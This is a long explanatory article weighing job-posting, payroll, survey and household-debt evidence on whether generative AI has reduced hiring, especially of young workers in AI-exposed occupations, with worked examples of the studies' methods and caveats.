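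New York Fed economists used postings from the same supplier over nearly the same years but reached a different conclusion in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. They compared quarterly postings for highly exposed occupations, those scoring at least 0.2 on observed exposure (the score built from Claude usage), with postings for all other occupations. Postings for the exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped widening after 2023. A gap caused by AI should have opened after ChatGPT's release and probably kept growing. The economists concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main driver.

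*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, by Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, compares job postings across firms and industries, rather than occupations, from September 2023 to November 2025. It takes each industry's AI use from a Census Bureau survey and measures each firm's by the share of its past adverts that asked for AI or machine-learning skills. It finds no sign that heavier adopters went on to post fewer jobs. Among firms, AI would have raised postings by 0.04% to 0.13% if the whole association were causal, which the paper doesn't claim.

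The industry estimates are much less precise. Six months after a change in adoption, the estimate is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.19. For an industry where 10% of businesses use AI, that means 0.3% fewer postings than if none did, with a 95% range from about 4% fewer to 3% more. A cut of a few percent could therefore have gone undetected.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) also found no statistically significant change in postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations. The average American worker they surveyed put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

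| Study | What it compares | Period | Result for postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Occupations easier and harder to replace, at similar exposure | 2018 to mid-2025 | 12% relative fall, still growing |
| Liberty Street Economics | More and less exposed occupations | 2018 to 2025 | Relative fall that began before ChatGPT |
| Liu and Webber | Firms and industries that use AI more or less | September 2023 to November 2025 | No cut |

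### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the comparison groups. For example, two equally exposed occupations might each start with 100 postings. Postings might then fall to 94 in the occupation that is easy to replace and rise to 106 in the other, where AI makes workers more useful. The World Bank method would show a relative fall of 11%, which overstates the replaceable occupation's 6% loss. The New York Fed method would show no change, because it would put both occupations in the exposed group, which has 200 postings before and after. Comparison groups can't be the whole explanation, though, because observed exposure already gives automated use more weight than assisted use.

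Liu and Webber's result is easier to reconcile with the others. If an insurer stops advertising for 20 clerks and advertises for 20 salespeople instead, its total number of postings doesn't change. Liu and Webber acknowledge that this could hide a large loss in some occupations. Their data also begin about nine months after ChatGPT's release, so their comparison would miss an early one-time drop. A firm that replaces its clerks with bought software but never advertises for AI skills counts as a non-adopter. In 2025 only 5.5% of firms had posted an AI-related job, while 10% of the businesses surveyed said they used AI.

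The hardest disagreement to resolve is about what was happening before ChatGPT. Suppose the gap between two groups of occupations was zero until 2020 and then widened by 4 points every year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising interest rates. A before-and-after comparison would subtract the average gap for 2018 to 2022, which is 2.4 points, from the gap in each later year. The estimated effect would be about 10 points in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, even though the trend didn't change when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. So an effect that grows every year, like the World Bank's, isn't by itself good evidence that AI is the cause.

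An event study estimates the gap separately for each period, so it can reveal such a trend, and the New York Fed's does. Liu's team also ran an event study and reports no significant difference in trends, which must mean before the launch, since the gap afterward is the main result. Both findings could be correct, because the two teams sorted occupations differently. Running both sets of scores through the same regression would show whether the sorting explains the disagreement. It might, given how much Yin and Ogut's estimates changed with the platform data behind their score. Until someone runs that comparison, I would treat the World Bank's 18% as an upper estimate. It is a relative figure, and any earlier trend that the matching on exposure missed would inflate it.

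### Are junior postings falling faster?

The studies also disagree about junior jobs. Liberty Street Economics reports that junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations have moved broadly in parallel. In the World Bank data, the relative fall was 20% for jobs that don't require extensive experience, compared with 12% overall. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) also uses Lightcast data and compares the year after ChatGPT's release with the year before. Postings for junior software developers fell about 14% relative to senior ones and 11 to 13% relative to junior postings in other computer occupations. The balance between junior and senior postings for mechanical engineers showed no clear break.

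The definition of "junior" may explain part of this. Lightcast labels an advert junior or senior only if its title or text makes that clear, and in one sample of 9.4 million adverts about 87% got neither label. A comparison of labeled adverts, like the New York Fed's, may leave out most of the market. Westby and colleagues define a junior job as one that asks for three years of experience or less. This covers many more adverts, but an employer can move a job from one group to the other by changing the experience requirement. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior adverts, and employers raise the requirement in 7 of the junior ones from three years to four. There are then 93 junior and 107 senior adverts, so junior adverts have fallen 13% relative to senior ones even though the total number of jobs is the same.

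Employers seem to have edited their adverts in this way. Westby and colleagues found that the average experience required of software developers rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years in the twelve months after the third quarter of 2022. Nearly all the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles. New graduates are shut out either way, but using the 14% to count lost jobs would overstate the losses.

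The timing makes me doubt that AI caused the whole drop. The gap between junior and senior postings opened almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, so for AI to be the cause, employers would have had to change their hiring plans within weeks. Software hiring was also cooling after a boom, and Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers ask for more from applicants when the labor market is weak.

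### How a language model reads an advert

Experience requirements are easy to extract because they are numbers, but measuring changes in the work itself means reading the text. Three Purdue University researchers did this in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They started with 188 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025, too many to put through a language model. So they drew a random 5% of each half-year's postings from every combination of occupation, industry and seniority, dropping combinations with fewer than 20 postings. This left 9.37 million postings.

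A small version of Meta's Llama model first listed the tasks in each advert, using the job title, the text and the skills that Lightcast had already found, which average 13 per advert. The prompt called for 3 to 10 tasks and excluded pay, benefits, qualifications and any tasks that such jobs usually involve but the advert doesn't describe. The model also matched each task to a group of skills. Tasks matched to specialized skills count twice as much as those matched to common skills, such as communication. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored each task 1, 0.5 or 0 using a version of the 2023 exposure rubric.

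In one example, the researchers score an advert for a retail sales associate that lists seven tasks. Six, such as greeting customers and handling cash, score 0. The seventh, monitoring inventory and reporting shortages, scores 0.5 because AI would need extra software to help with it. Four of the tasks, including that one, are specialized and count double, and the other three are common, so the total weight is 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 and the advert's exposure is 0.5 × 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.07, which is the result with equal weights.) An advert for a senior technical consultant scores 0.87.

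Lightcast's software supplies the skills and the seniority label. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society, and applies a confidence threshold to each match.

The Purdue team checked its exposure scores mainly by averaging them by occupation and comparing them with the 2023 ratings. The two correlated highly, which supports the ranking of occupations but is weak evidence about change over time, the subject of the paper. Because the same two models scored every year's adverts, a constant error, such as rating every task slightly too high, would mostly cancel out of the trend. An error that depends on how employers write adverts would not cancel if the writing changed. A better check would be to have people label a few hundred adverts from 2021 and a few hundred from 2025, without knowing the dates, and compare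 the models' error rates in the two years.

### Hiring for other jobs or rewriting the same ones

The average AI exposure of job postings can fall because employers advertise different jobs or describe the same jobs differently.

| | Share before | Exposure before | Share after | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50% | 0.8 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Job B | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.40 |

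A method called the Kitagawa decomposition splits the fall of 0.10 into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{E} = \sum_c \Delta w_c\,\bar{E}_c + \sum_c \bar{w}_c\,\Delta E_c$$

Here $w_c$ is job $c$'s share of postings, $E_c$ is its exposure, $\Delta$ is the change between the two periods, and a bar means the average of the two periods. The first sum is the effect of the change in job mix. Job A loses 10 points of share at an average exposure of 0.75, and job B gains 10 points at 0.2, so average exposure falls by 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.055. The second sum is the effect of rewritten postings. Job A's exposure drops by 0.1 and its average share is 45%, so average exposure falls by another 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

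The Purdue team's headline figures use a three-part version, which measures both effects from the starting values. In the example, the mix accounts for 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 and rewriting for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Their sum, 0.11, is 0.01 too high because employers were posting fewer adverts for job A as they rewrote it. The correction of −0.01 is called the interaction. The team then ignores the signs and divides each part by the total of 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.12, which gives 50% for the mix, 42% for rewriting and 8% for the interaction.

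The real figures are close to these. The Purdue team attributes 52% of the change between the third quarter of 2023 and mid-2025 to the mix of jobs, 39.5% to rewriting and 8.5% to the interaction. They describe these as shares of the decline, which is slightly misleading because the interaction in the example would count as 8% of the fall even though it made the fall smaller.

Average exposure fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after. If every advert listed ten equally weighted tasks, this fall of 0.015 would be equivalent to about one advert in seven swapping a task that AI can do for one that it can't.

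Some of the fall also started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, and the mix of senior jobs was already shifting toward less exposed work in the second quarter of that year. The effect of rewriting fits an AI explanation better, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused it. That effect stayed near zero until the third quarter of 2023, about when business versions of chatbots became widely available, and then grew. It was also about the same size when the researchers compared postings only within industries, which removes any shift from, say, finance to restaurants.

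Rewriting accounted for 45% of the change among jobs with no seniority label, 24% among senior jobs and 18% among junior ones. In the software study, nearly all of the rise in required experience happened within job titles. The two findings are compatible because the software study measured how much experience employers asked for, while the Purdue team measured what the work involves, and an employer can ask for two more years of experience for the same tasks.

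The 39.5% probably overstates how much employers rewrote their adverts. The researchers compared groups of adverts with the same occupation, industry and seniority, but the employers in each group can change from year to year. If startups stop hiring developers while larger software firms continue, the average developer advert changes even if no employer rewrites its adverts. A decline in remote work could have a similar effect, because the groups don't separate remote adverts from others. Remote adverts fell from 6.1% to 5.1% of postings, and their exposure before ChatGPT averaged 0.645, compared with 0.386 for other adverts. Lightcast records the employer, so a researcher could measure rewriting directly by following the same firm's adverts for the same job title over several years.

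Even if employers were really rewriting their adverts, that would be an ambiguous sign of displacement. An insurer that has AI write its routine letters has no reason to list letter-writing in its next advert for a clerk, so the advert's AI-exposure score falls. If the insurer instead expects the clerk to write those letters with AI, it may keep the task in the advert, and the score won't change even if the insurer now needs half as many clerks.

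### What corrupts the signal

Some postings have no real vacancy behind them. A firm may post one to collect résumés, to look as if it is growing, or to satisfy a rule that it must advertise a job it has already promised to someone. Lightcast counts a posting as active for at most 60 days, which limits the effect of postings that employers forget to take down, but not of those they repost.

These "ghost jobs" mainly distort trends when their share of postings changes, because a constant share cancels out of any percentage change. Suppose an occupation has 80 real vacancies and 20 ghost postings. If employers cut the real vacancies by a quarter and leave the ghost postings up, the total falls by only a fifth, from 100 to 80. If they also add 20 more ghost postings, the total returns to 100 and the cut disappears from the data. Nobody can detect this from the postings alone. Comparing postings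 with later hires would help, but hires per posting also fall when employers become choosier or can't find suitable people.

AI-written adverts could distort the text measures more than the counts. For example, a warehouse advert might list three physical tasks and have an exposure score of 0. If the manager asks a chatbot to improve it, and the chatbot adds "prepare shift reports" and "answer supplier emails", two of the five tasks are now exposed. With equal weights, the score rises to 0.4, although the job is the same. Such padding would have hidden some of the decline that the Purdue team measured. But a chatbot might instead add a line about building relationships in person, which would lower the score, so the direction of the error isn't obvious. The counts are less vulnerable because Lightcast identifies duplicates by title, employer and location, so an advert reworded by a chatbot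 doesn't count as a new posting unless one of those details, such as the title, changes.

Firms can also add AI terms to job adverts to impress applicants or investors, so studies that use those terms to identify adopters may overcount them. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead identifies adopters by their adverts for a "GenAI integrator", which are probably a better sign of real adoption than a mention of AI skills.

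A rising share of adverts that mention AI doesn't necessarily mean rising demand either. Westby and colleagues found that the share of software adverts asking for AI or machine-learning skills rose from 10.5% in October 2022 to 13.1% in October 2024. The number of such adverts fell by about a fifth over the same period. The share rose only because other software adverts fell faster. Among junior jobs, adverts asking for these skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, a drop of 46%. (The paper gives 86%, because it divides by the later figure.)

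A change in the mix of sources can also produce a trend. Popa, Oprea and Bâra's *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) reports a sharp rise in AI skills after 2021 and a decline in routine tasks such as data entry, based on a keyword search of 157,552 adverts. The adverts came from a dozen public collections, including a general sample of American jobs from 2019, a set of European healthcare jobs and three sets of AI jobs. If the AI sets are mostly recent, the trend would appear even if employers had not changed the wording of their adverts.

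Lightcast's data are far more consistent, but they are still affected by changes in which jobs employers advertise online. Liu and Webber warn that this makes long-term comparisons difficult, and they used only data from after 2022. The World Bank and New York Fed comparisons both go back to 2018. If restaurants and shops moved from window signs to online job boards during those years, postings for low-exposure jobs would have risen with no extra hiring. Postings for exposed occupations would then seem to decline by comparison, possibly starting before ChatGPT's release.

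## What do payroll records show?

Payroll records don't show that AI has reduced total employment in the United States, but they do show employment among the youngest workers in AI-exposed jobs falling well behind that of people the same age in other jobs. The main evidence is a Stanford University study of records from the payroll processor ADP. Its headline figure, a 19% shortfall, is the gap between these two groups, and it shrinks considerably when the researchers account for education or compare workers within the same firm.

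### Inside the ADP panel

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to follow a fixed panel of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans, and the panel covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Keeping the same firms throughout prevents changes in ADP's client list from looking like changes in employment. If ADP signed up a large hospital chain, for example, the number of nurses in its records would jump even if no employer had hired more nurses.

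ADP matches each worker's job title to an official occupation code. The researchers ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings and divided them into five groups. Across all ages, employment in the panel rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed group. That growth is hard to reconcile with widespread displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

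Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If those jobs had grown by 15% and the number of exposed jobs had been the same, the gap would be 23%.

The number of jobs involved is small. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public tracker built on ADP records, uses a similar panel, which had 4.6 million workers in November 2022. About 340,000 of them (7.4%) were aged 22 to 25. According to the study, about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups, which would be roughly 194,000 people. An 11% fall is about 21,000 jobs. If their employment had kept pace, it would be about 41,000 higher, a shortfall equal to 0.9% of the panel. Spread over 43 months, that shortfall would be too small to see in a national total.

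### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker joins a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a separation when a worker leaves it. They divide each twelve-month total by the headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas direct replacement of staff should have raised it.

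Slower hiring shrinks the youngest group quickly because workers age out of it. Suppose an insurer employs 40 clerks aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten turn 26 and the insurer hires ten 22-year-olds. If it cuts hiring to five a year and fires nobody, it has 35 young clerks after one year and 20 after four.

From then on, only five clerks turn 26 each year, so the next age group starts to shrink too. The gap should therefore move up the age range even if employers treat older workers as before. Employment among 26-to-30-year-olds in the most exposed group has already fallen 7 points relative to the least exposed. In a smaller panel of firms with records back to 2018, the fall is 5 points but not statistically significant. A wider gap at that age in 2027 would not by itself mean that AI had begun to displace experienced staff.

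The finding that layoffs play no part is less certain than the finding about hiring, because separations include quits as well as layoffs. Workers quit less when few firms are hiring, so layoffs could have risen while total separations fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

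A general hiring slowdown could also open a gap without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter the labor market at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze hurts new entrants most. But the researchers report that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, groups in which exposed and unexposed workers depend more equally on new hiring.

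### Pay, and the kind of AI use

Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and unexposed jobs. Changes in who is employed could distort the average, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Among stayers, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship to exposure. Employers may simply be slow to change salaries. ADP's base pay figures also leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which tend to be largest in exposed occupations.

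*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, did find a loss of earnings, because it followed graduates instead of jobs. It found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both results can be right, because payroll data sorted by occupation can't show the loss from such moves. If a graduate who would have earned $60,000 as a junior analyst takes a $40,000 job in a shop, the graduate earns a third less, but pay for analysts and shop workers is unchanged.

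Moves of this kind would also explain why unemployment among graduates hasn't jumped. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in the household survey for June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers. They also found no statistically significant increase when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

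The evidence that ties the ADP gap most closely to AI concerns how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automated, assisted and overall use of Claude in one regression. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was 4% for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Assisted use had no significant link to young people's employment and a small positive link for workers over 40.

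A slump in the technology industry wouldn't obviously produce that pattern by age and type of use. But Claude itself labeled the conversations. The earliest Anthropic data in the study was also released in March 2025, more than two years after the gap began to open, so the labels can't show that automation came before the fall in hiring.

### How 13% became 19%

Anyone who has followed the study since its first release has seen four headline figures from two different methods.

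| Data through | Method | Shortfall, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Regression with firm controls | 13% |
| September 2025 | Regression with firm controls | 16% |
| July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

The 16% figure was the headline result of the November version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), so the rise from 16% to 19% reflects both a change of method and nine more months of data. Only the 15% and 19% figures are directly comparable. The rise from 15% to 19% averaged about 0.36 points a month over 11 months, compared with about 0.47 points a month between ChatGPT's release and July 2025. Rounding could account for the difference in pace, but there is no sign that the gap is widening faster.

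The regression estimates, for each firm $f$, exposure group $q$ and month $t$,

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

where $y$ is the number of young workers, $\alpha$ absorbs the usual size of each group in each firm, and $\beta$ absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in a given month. What remains, $\gamma$, is the change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm. If a firm cuts all its young staff by 10%, $\beta$ takes up the whole cut and $\gamma$ is zero.

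The simple comparison includes differences between firms, which can be a strength or a weakness. Suppose a software company cuts its young staff from 100 to 80 while a restaurant chain grows from 100 to 110. The simple comparison shows a shortfall of 27%. Neither firm affects the regression's estimate, since neither employs both kinds of worker. The regression therefore misses a real effect if AI caused the software company's cuts, but the simple comparison wrongly attributes the cuts to AI if a shortage of funding caused them.

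The researchers now prefer the simple comparison because, they write, it requires no modeling choices. The regression's results have also become unstable, which is another reason not to rely on it. In the first release, the estimated fall in the most exposed group was 11.7 log points, or about 11%. With the same rules for choosing firms, the current data give 5.3 log points, or about 5%, and a fall that size could easily be chance ($p = 0.26$). The estimate for the second most exposed group changed little, from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Between the two releases, the researchers added months of data, improved the matching of occupation codes and filled in missing job titles.

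The published headline figure rose, but the controlled estimate for the most exposed workers fell by more than half. A looser rule that includes more firms gives a statistically significant 6.8 log points. The evidence still points to a decline within firms, but its size is uncertain, and 19% is better read as the upper end of AI's possible effect on this group than as a central estimate.

### Who the panel misses

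ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers in the sample. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one. This choice affects the results. Without any filling, employment of young workers in the most exposed group in June 2026 was 92% of its November 2022 level. Using only earlier records to fill gaps gives 93%, and using both earlier and later records, as the main results do, gives 88%.

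The reason is probably that filling from the future adds people to the November 2022 count but can't add anyone to the June 2026 count, because no later months exist to copy from. That lowers the index for every group of jobs, exposed or not. The gap between groups should be less affected than the 11% fall, and the least exposed group grows under all three methods, so the researchers conclude that the filling doesn't drive their findings.

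The panel also contains only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and such firms tend to do well. Their employment grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in the official national count. Very few have under ten employees, so if startups have been hiring the juniors that large firms no longer take, the panel includes the lost jobs but not the new ones. The gap looks similar when firms can enter and leave the panel, but new small businesses are still scarce in ADP's data.

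The result hardest to reconcile with ADP's data comes from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment among young workers in the most exposed group fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed group in ADP's data, but 2.2 points in the survey, a decline statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Change in most exposed jobs relative to least exposed, ages 22–25, 2022–2024 | ADP | Survey |
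|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |

The two sources agree closely on white-collar services, although the survey's margin of error there runs from 7 to 35 points. They disagree about schools, hospitals and government. ADP's panel has too many workers in white-collar services (34% of its young workers, against 22% in the survey) and too few in schools, hospitals and government, but this explains little of the disagreement. Applying the survey's sector shares to ADP's sector results would narrow the overall gap by only about 2 points. Some of the rest may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 change to the survey's population weights. Counting respondents without weights doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points. Brynjolfsson and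 colleagues warn against applying their figure to the whole economy.

The monthly household survey is too small to settle the matter. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. A count of 35 has a standard error of about 17% from chance alone.

Payroll data's advantage over the household survey is precision rather than speed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which used the survey, came out in 2025, the same year as the first results from ADP payroll data.

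Results also depend on the choice of private data. In a study of online career profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed occupations. But when the Stanford team ran the same kind of regression on ADP's records, the link with AI exposure grew stronger after they accounted for remote work. One difference is that ADP's records identify juniors by age, while the profiles identify them by the seniority of the role.

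### Education and the years before ChatGPT

Controlling for education weakens the results more than any other control. In the panel going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces that fall to 9 points, significant only at the 10% level. In the panel starting in 2021, the same control reduces the fall from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer significant. Controlling for exposure to interest rates changes almost nothing.

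Which estimate is better depends on what the education variable stands for. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, employers would hire fewer of them into all graduate jobs, and the smaller figure would be closer to AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. They treat the two figures as a range.

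Education and AI exposure overlap, which also limits how well any statistical control can separate their effects. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, so the data contain no low-exposure jobs held mostly by graduates to compare with high-exposure ones. The comparison is cleaner among jobs where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. In those jobs, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this pattern extends to workers up to age 30.

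Exposed occupations were also losing ground before ChatGPT was released. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points early in the pandemic, when office work could move online, and lost that gain between mid-2020 and November 2022. They have since lost about 17 points more. The researchers argue that this is more than a return to normal, because the decline continued for over three years after the pandemic gain was gone.

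That is a good argument against the pandemic as the sole cause. But the speed of the decline hardly changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, averaging roughly 0.45 points a month before and 0.40 after. On its dashboard page, the lab reports that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier ones mostly to causes other than AI.

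Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary released with the revision. They still think AI plausibly contributes to the gap, mainly because the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate.

### Reading the Canaries Dashboard

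Stanford and ADP launched the dashboard in June 2026 to update these comparisons every month. The first edition came out about six weeks after the end of April, the last month it covered. The official jobs report provides total employment sooner. The household survey also provides data by occupation and age sooner, but it has too few respondents in a single occupation and age group to show a reliable trend. Readers can look up software developers or customer service representatives by age group and download results by occupation, but they can't download the payroll records themselves.

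The dashboard includes only firms with five years of continuous records, and the five-year window moves forward each month. When it moves, some firms drop out of the entire history and others come in, so last year's figures can change between releases. Comparing two dates within the same release avoids this problem when tracking the gap. The window will stop including November 2022 in late 2027 unless the lab changes the design.

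The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations is by itself a poor guide to how exposed workers are doing, because it can narrow while their employment falls faster. Since ChatGPT's release, employment among women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk 4.5% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a gap of 5.8 points. Over the latest year, employment fell 5.4% in the most exposed occupations, but it also fell 3.6% in the least exposed, so the gap was only 1.8 points.

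The publishers describe the data differently. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, writes in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that the dashboard has already shown "AI's effects" on software development and customer service. The lab's page describes only a correlation between exposure and employment. ADP helps fund the lab and can review the study to protect confidential information, which is a reason to prefer the lab's more cautious wording.

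### Denmark

Researchers in Denmark can link workers' pay to whether their employer uses AI, which ADP's records do not allow. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined large surveys about chatbots with government records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported getting more done. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The work itself did change, with new tasks such as checking AI output.

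The Danish finding that the average effect is below 2% is consistent with the American results. In the Stanford data, young people in exposed jobs make up about 4% of workers, so if their employment falls 21 points behind, the average effect across all workers is under 1%. *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the Danish study, is more relevant because it looked at early-career jobs and found no effect there either.

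According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Denmark shows the same pattern by age, with young workers losing ground in exposed occupations. But the losses were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is the strongest evidence against AI having caused the ADP gap, since a gap caused by AI should be larger where firms use more of it, but it isn't conclusive. Employees use chatbots without encouragement, and a firm might hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve. The Danish results also stop two years after ChatGPT's release, while the American gap kept growing.

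Studies comparing American firms have found conflicting results. Hosseini and Lichtinger, using résumés and job postings, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not. Kharazian and colleagues found that the Ramp customers that spent the most on AI took on more entry-level staff. The Stanford team can't make this comparison with payroll data because ADP removes firms' names from the data it shares.

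The team instead compared states by how much they use Claude relative to their labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell about 19% in the states that use it most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. Heavy-use states probably also have more technology companies, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in the technology industry. ADP could match its client firms to records of AI spending or adoption before removing their names, which would show whether the hiring gap is wider at the firms that use AI most.

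## Do household debt and small loans give early warning?

Household debt mostly gives late warning of job losses, and small-dollar loans mostly go to workers whom AI is less likely to displace. When losing a job leads to serious delinquency (90 or more days behind on a loan), it usually takes many months. Pay deposits into bank accounts react much sooner, but the best-known published series based on them comes out at about the same time as the official jobs report and can't show young people whom employers never hired.

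### Ten months from layoff to statistic

Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk on January 10, 2026, and keeps paying her for two months as severance. Her savings and unemployment benefits then cover her bills for three more months.

| Date | What happens | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Her job ends | Employer, payroll processor |
| January to March | Severance arrives, spending dips slightly | Her bank and card issuer, faintly |
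| March 10 | Pay deposits stop | Her bank |
| March to June | Savings drain, card balance may rise | Her bank and card issuer |
| Mid-June | She misses a card payment | Card issuer |
| Mid-July | The payment is 30 days late | Credit bureaus |
| Mid-September | The payment is 90 days late | Credit bureaus |
| November 10 | The New York Fed publishes third-quarter figures | Everyone |

Derby (2026) reported those figures in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, exactly ten months after the layoff. If the clerk's state had let her claim unemployment benefits immediately, the weekly claims total published on January 22 would have included her.

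A small difference in timing can also lengthen the delay by a whole quarter. If she had lost her job three weeks later, on January 31, she would have missed her first payment in early July and been 90 days behind in early October. She would then have been counted in the fourth-quarter figures, which come out in February, three months after the third-quarter figures.

The timing in this example depends most on the clerk's savings. A colleague with no severance and no savings might miss a payment in mid-February, be 90 days late by mid-May and appear in the second-quarter figures in August. One with a year's savings would probably find work first and never appear in them. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2024*, 55% of adults reported having three months of expenses set aside, so a large minority would run out of money sooner than the clerk.

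The published rate then takes time to move, because the New York Fed's rate of new serious delinquencies is a sum over four quarters, as Liberty Street Economics' *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026) explains. If the share of card balances becoming seriously delinquent rose from 1.75% to 2.25% a quarter and stayed there, the annual rate would rise from 7% to 7.5% in the first quarter and take a year to reach its new level of 9%.

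### What the bank and the card issuer could see first

The clerk's spending would be a weak signal. *How Does Unemployment Affect Consumer Spending?* (2016), by Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, studied 210,000 checking accounts that received unemployment benefits by direct deposit. Monthly spending fell 6% when unemployment began, and lower work-related costs explained about a quarter of that drop. Spending then fell by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and by 11% when they ran out.

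For a household that spends $4,000 a month, the first drop in spending is $240, including about $60 for things like commuting and lunches. Most households' spending varies by more than $240 from month to month, so a bank couldn't identify newly unemployed customers this way. It could detect an average drop across thousands of accounts, but only if it already knew which accounts to average. The larger drop comes only when benefits end, about six months after the claim in most states. The sample also leaves out unemployed people who never claimed benefits.

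The card issuer has a better signal in how much the customer pays back. Suppose the clerk normally charges $3,000 a month and pays it off in full. When her pay stops in March, she charges $2,820 and pays only the $100 minimum to protect her savings. Her balance goes from $3,000 to $5,720 in one billing cycle. The issuer sees her payment fall by 97% in April, two months before she misses a payment.

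Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips found in *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (2024) that people with unused credit borrowed after losing a job, while people who had already reached their limits defaulted and ended up with less debt. These changes can cancel out in an average. If five laid-off workers each borrow $2,000 and lenders write off $2,000 for each of five others, the average balance of the ten doesn't change. To see the effect of job loss in card balances, analysts therefore need to separate borrowers by credit score or unused credit.

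### How Bank of America counts paychecks

Bank of America Institute's *The Institute Employment Report* (2026) is probably the most visible attempt to use deposits as a jobs indicator. The institute, the bank's research arm, counts the customer accounts that receive a paycheck each month and compares the total with that of a year earlier. It then adjusts for the difference between population growth and growth in the bank's customer accounts, but does not publish the exact formula.

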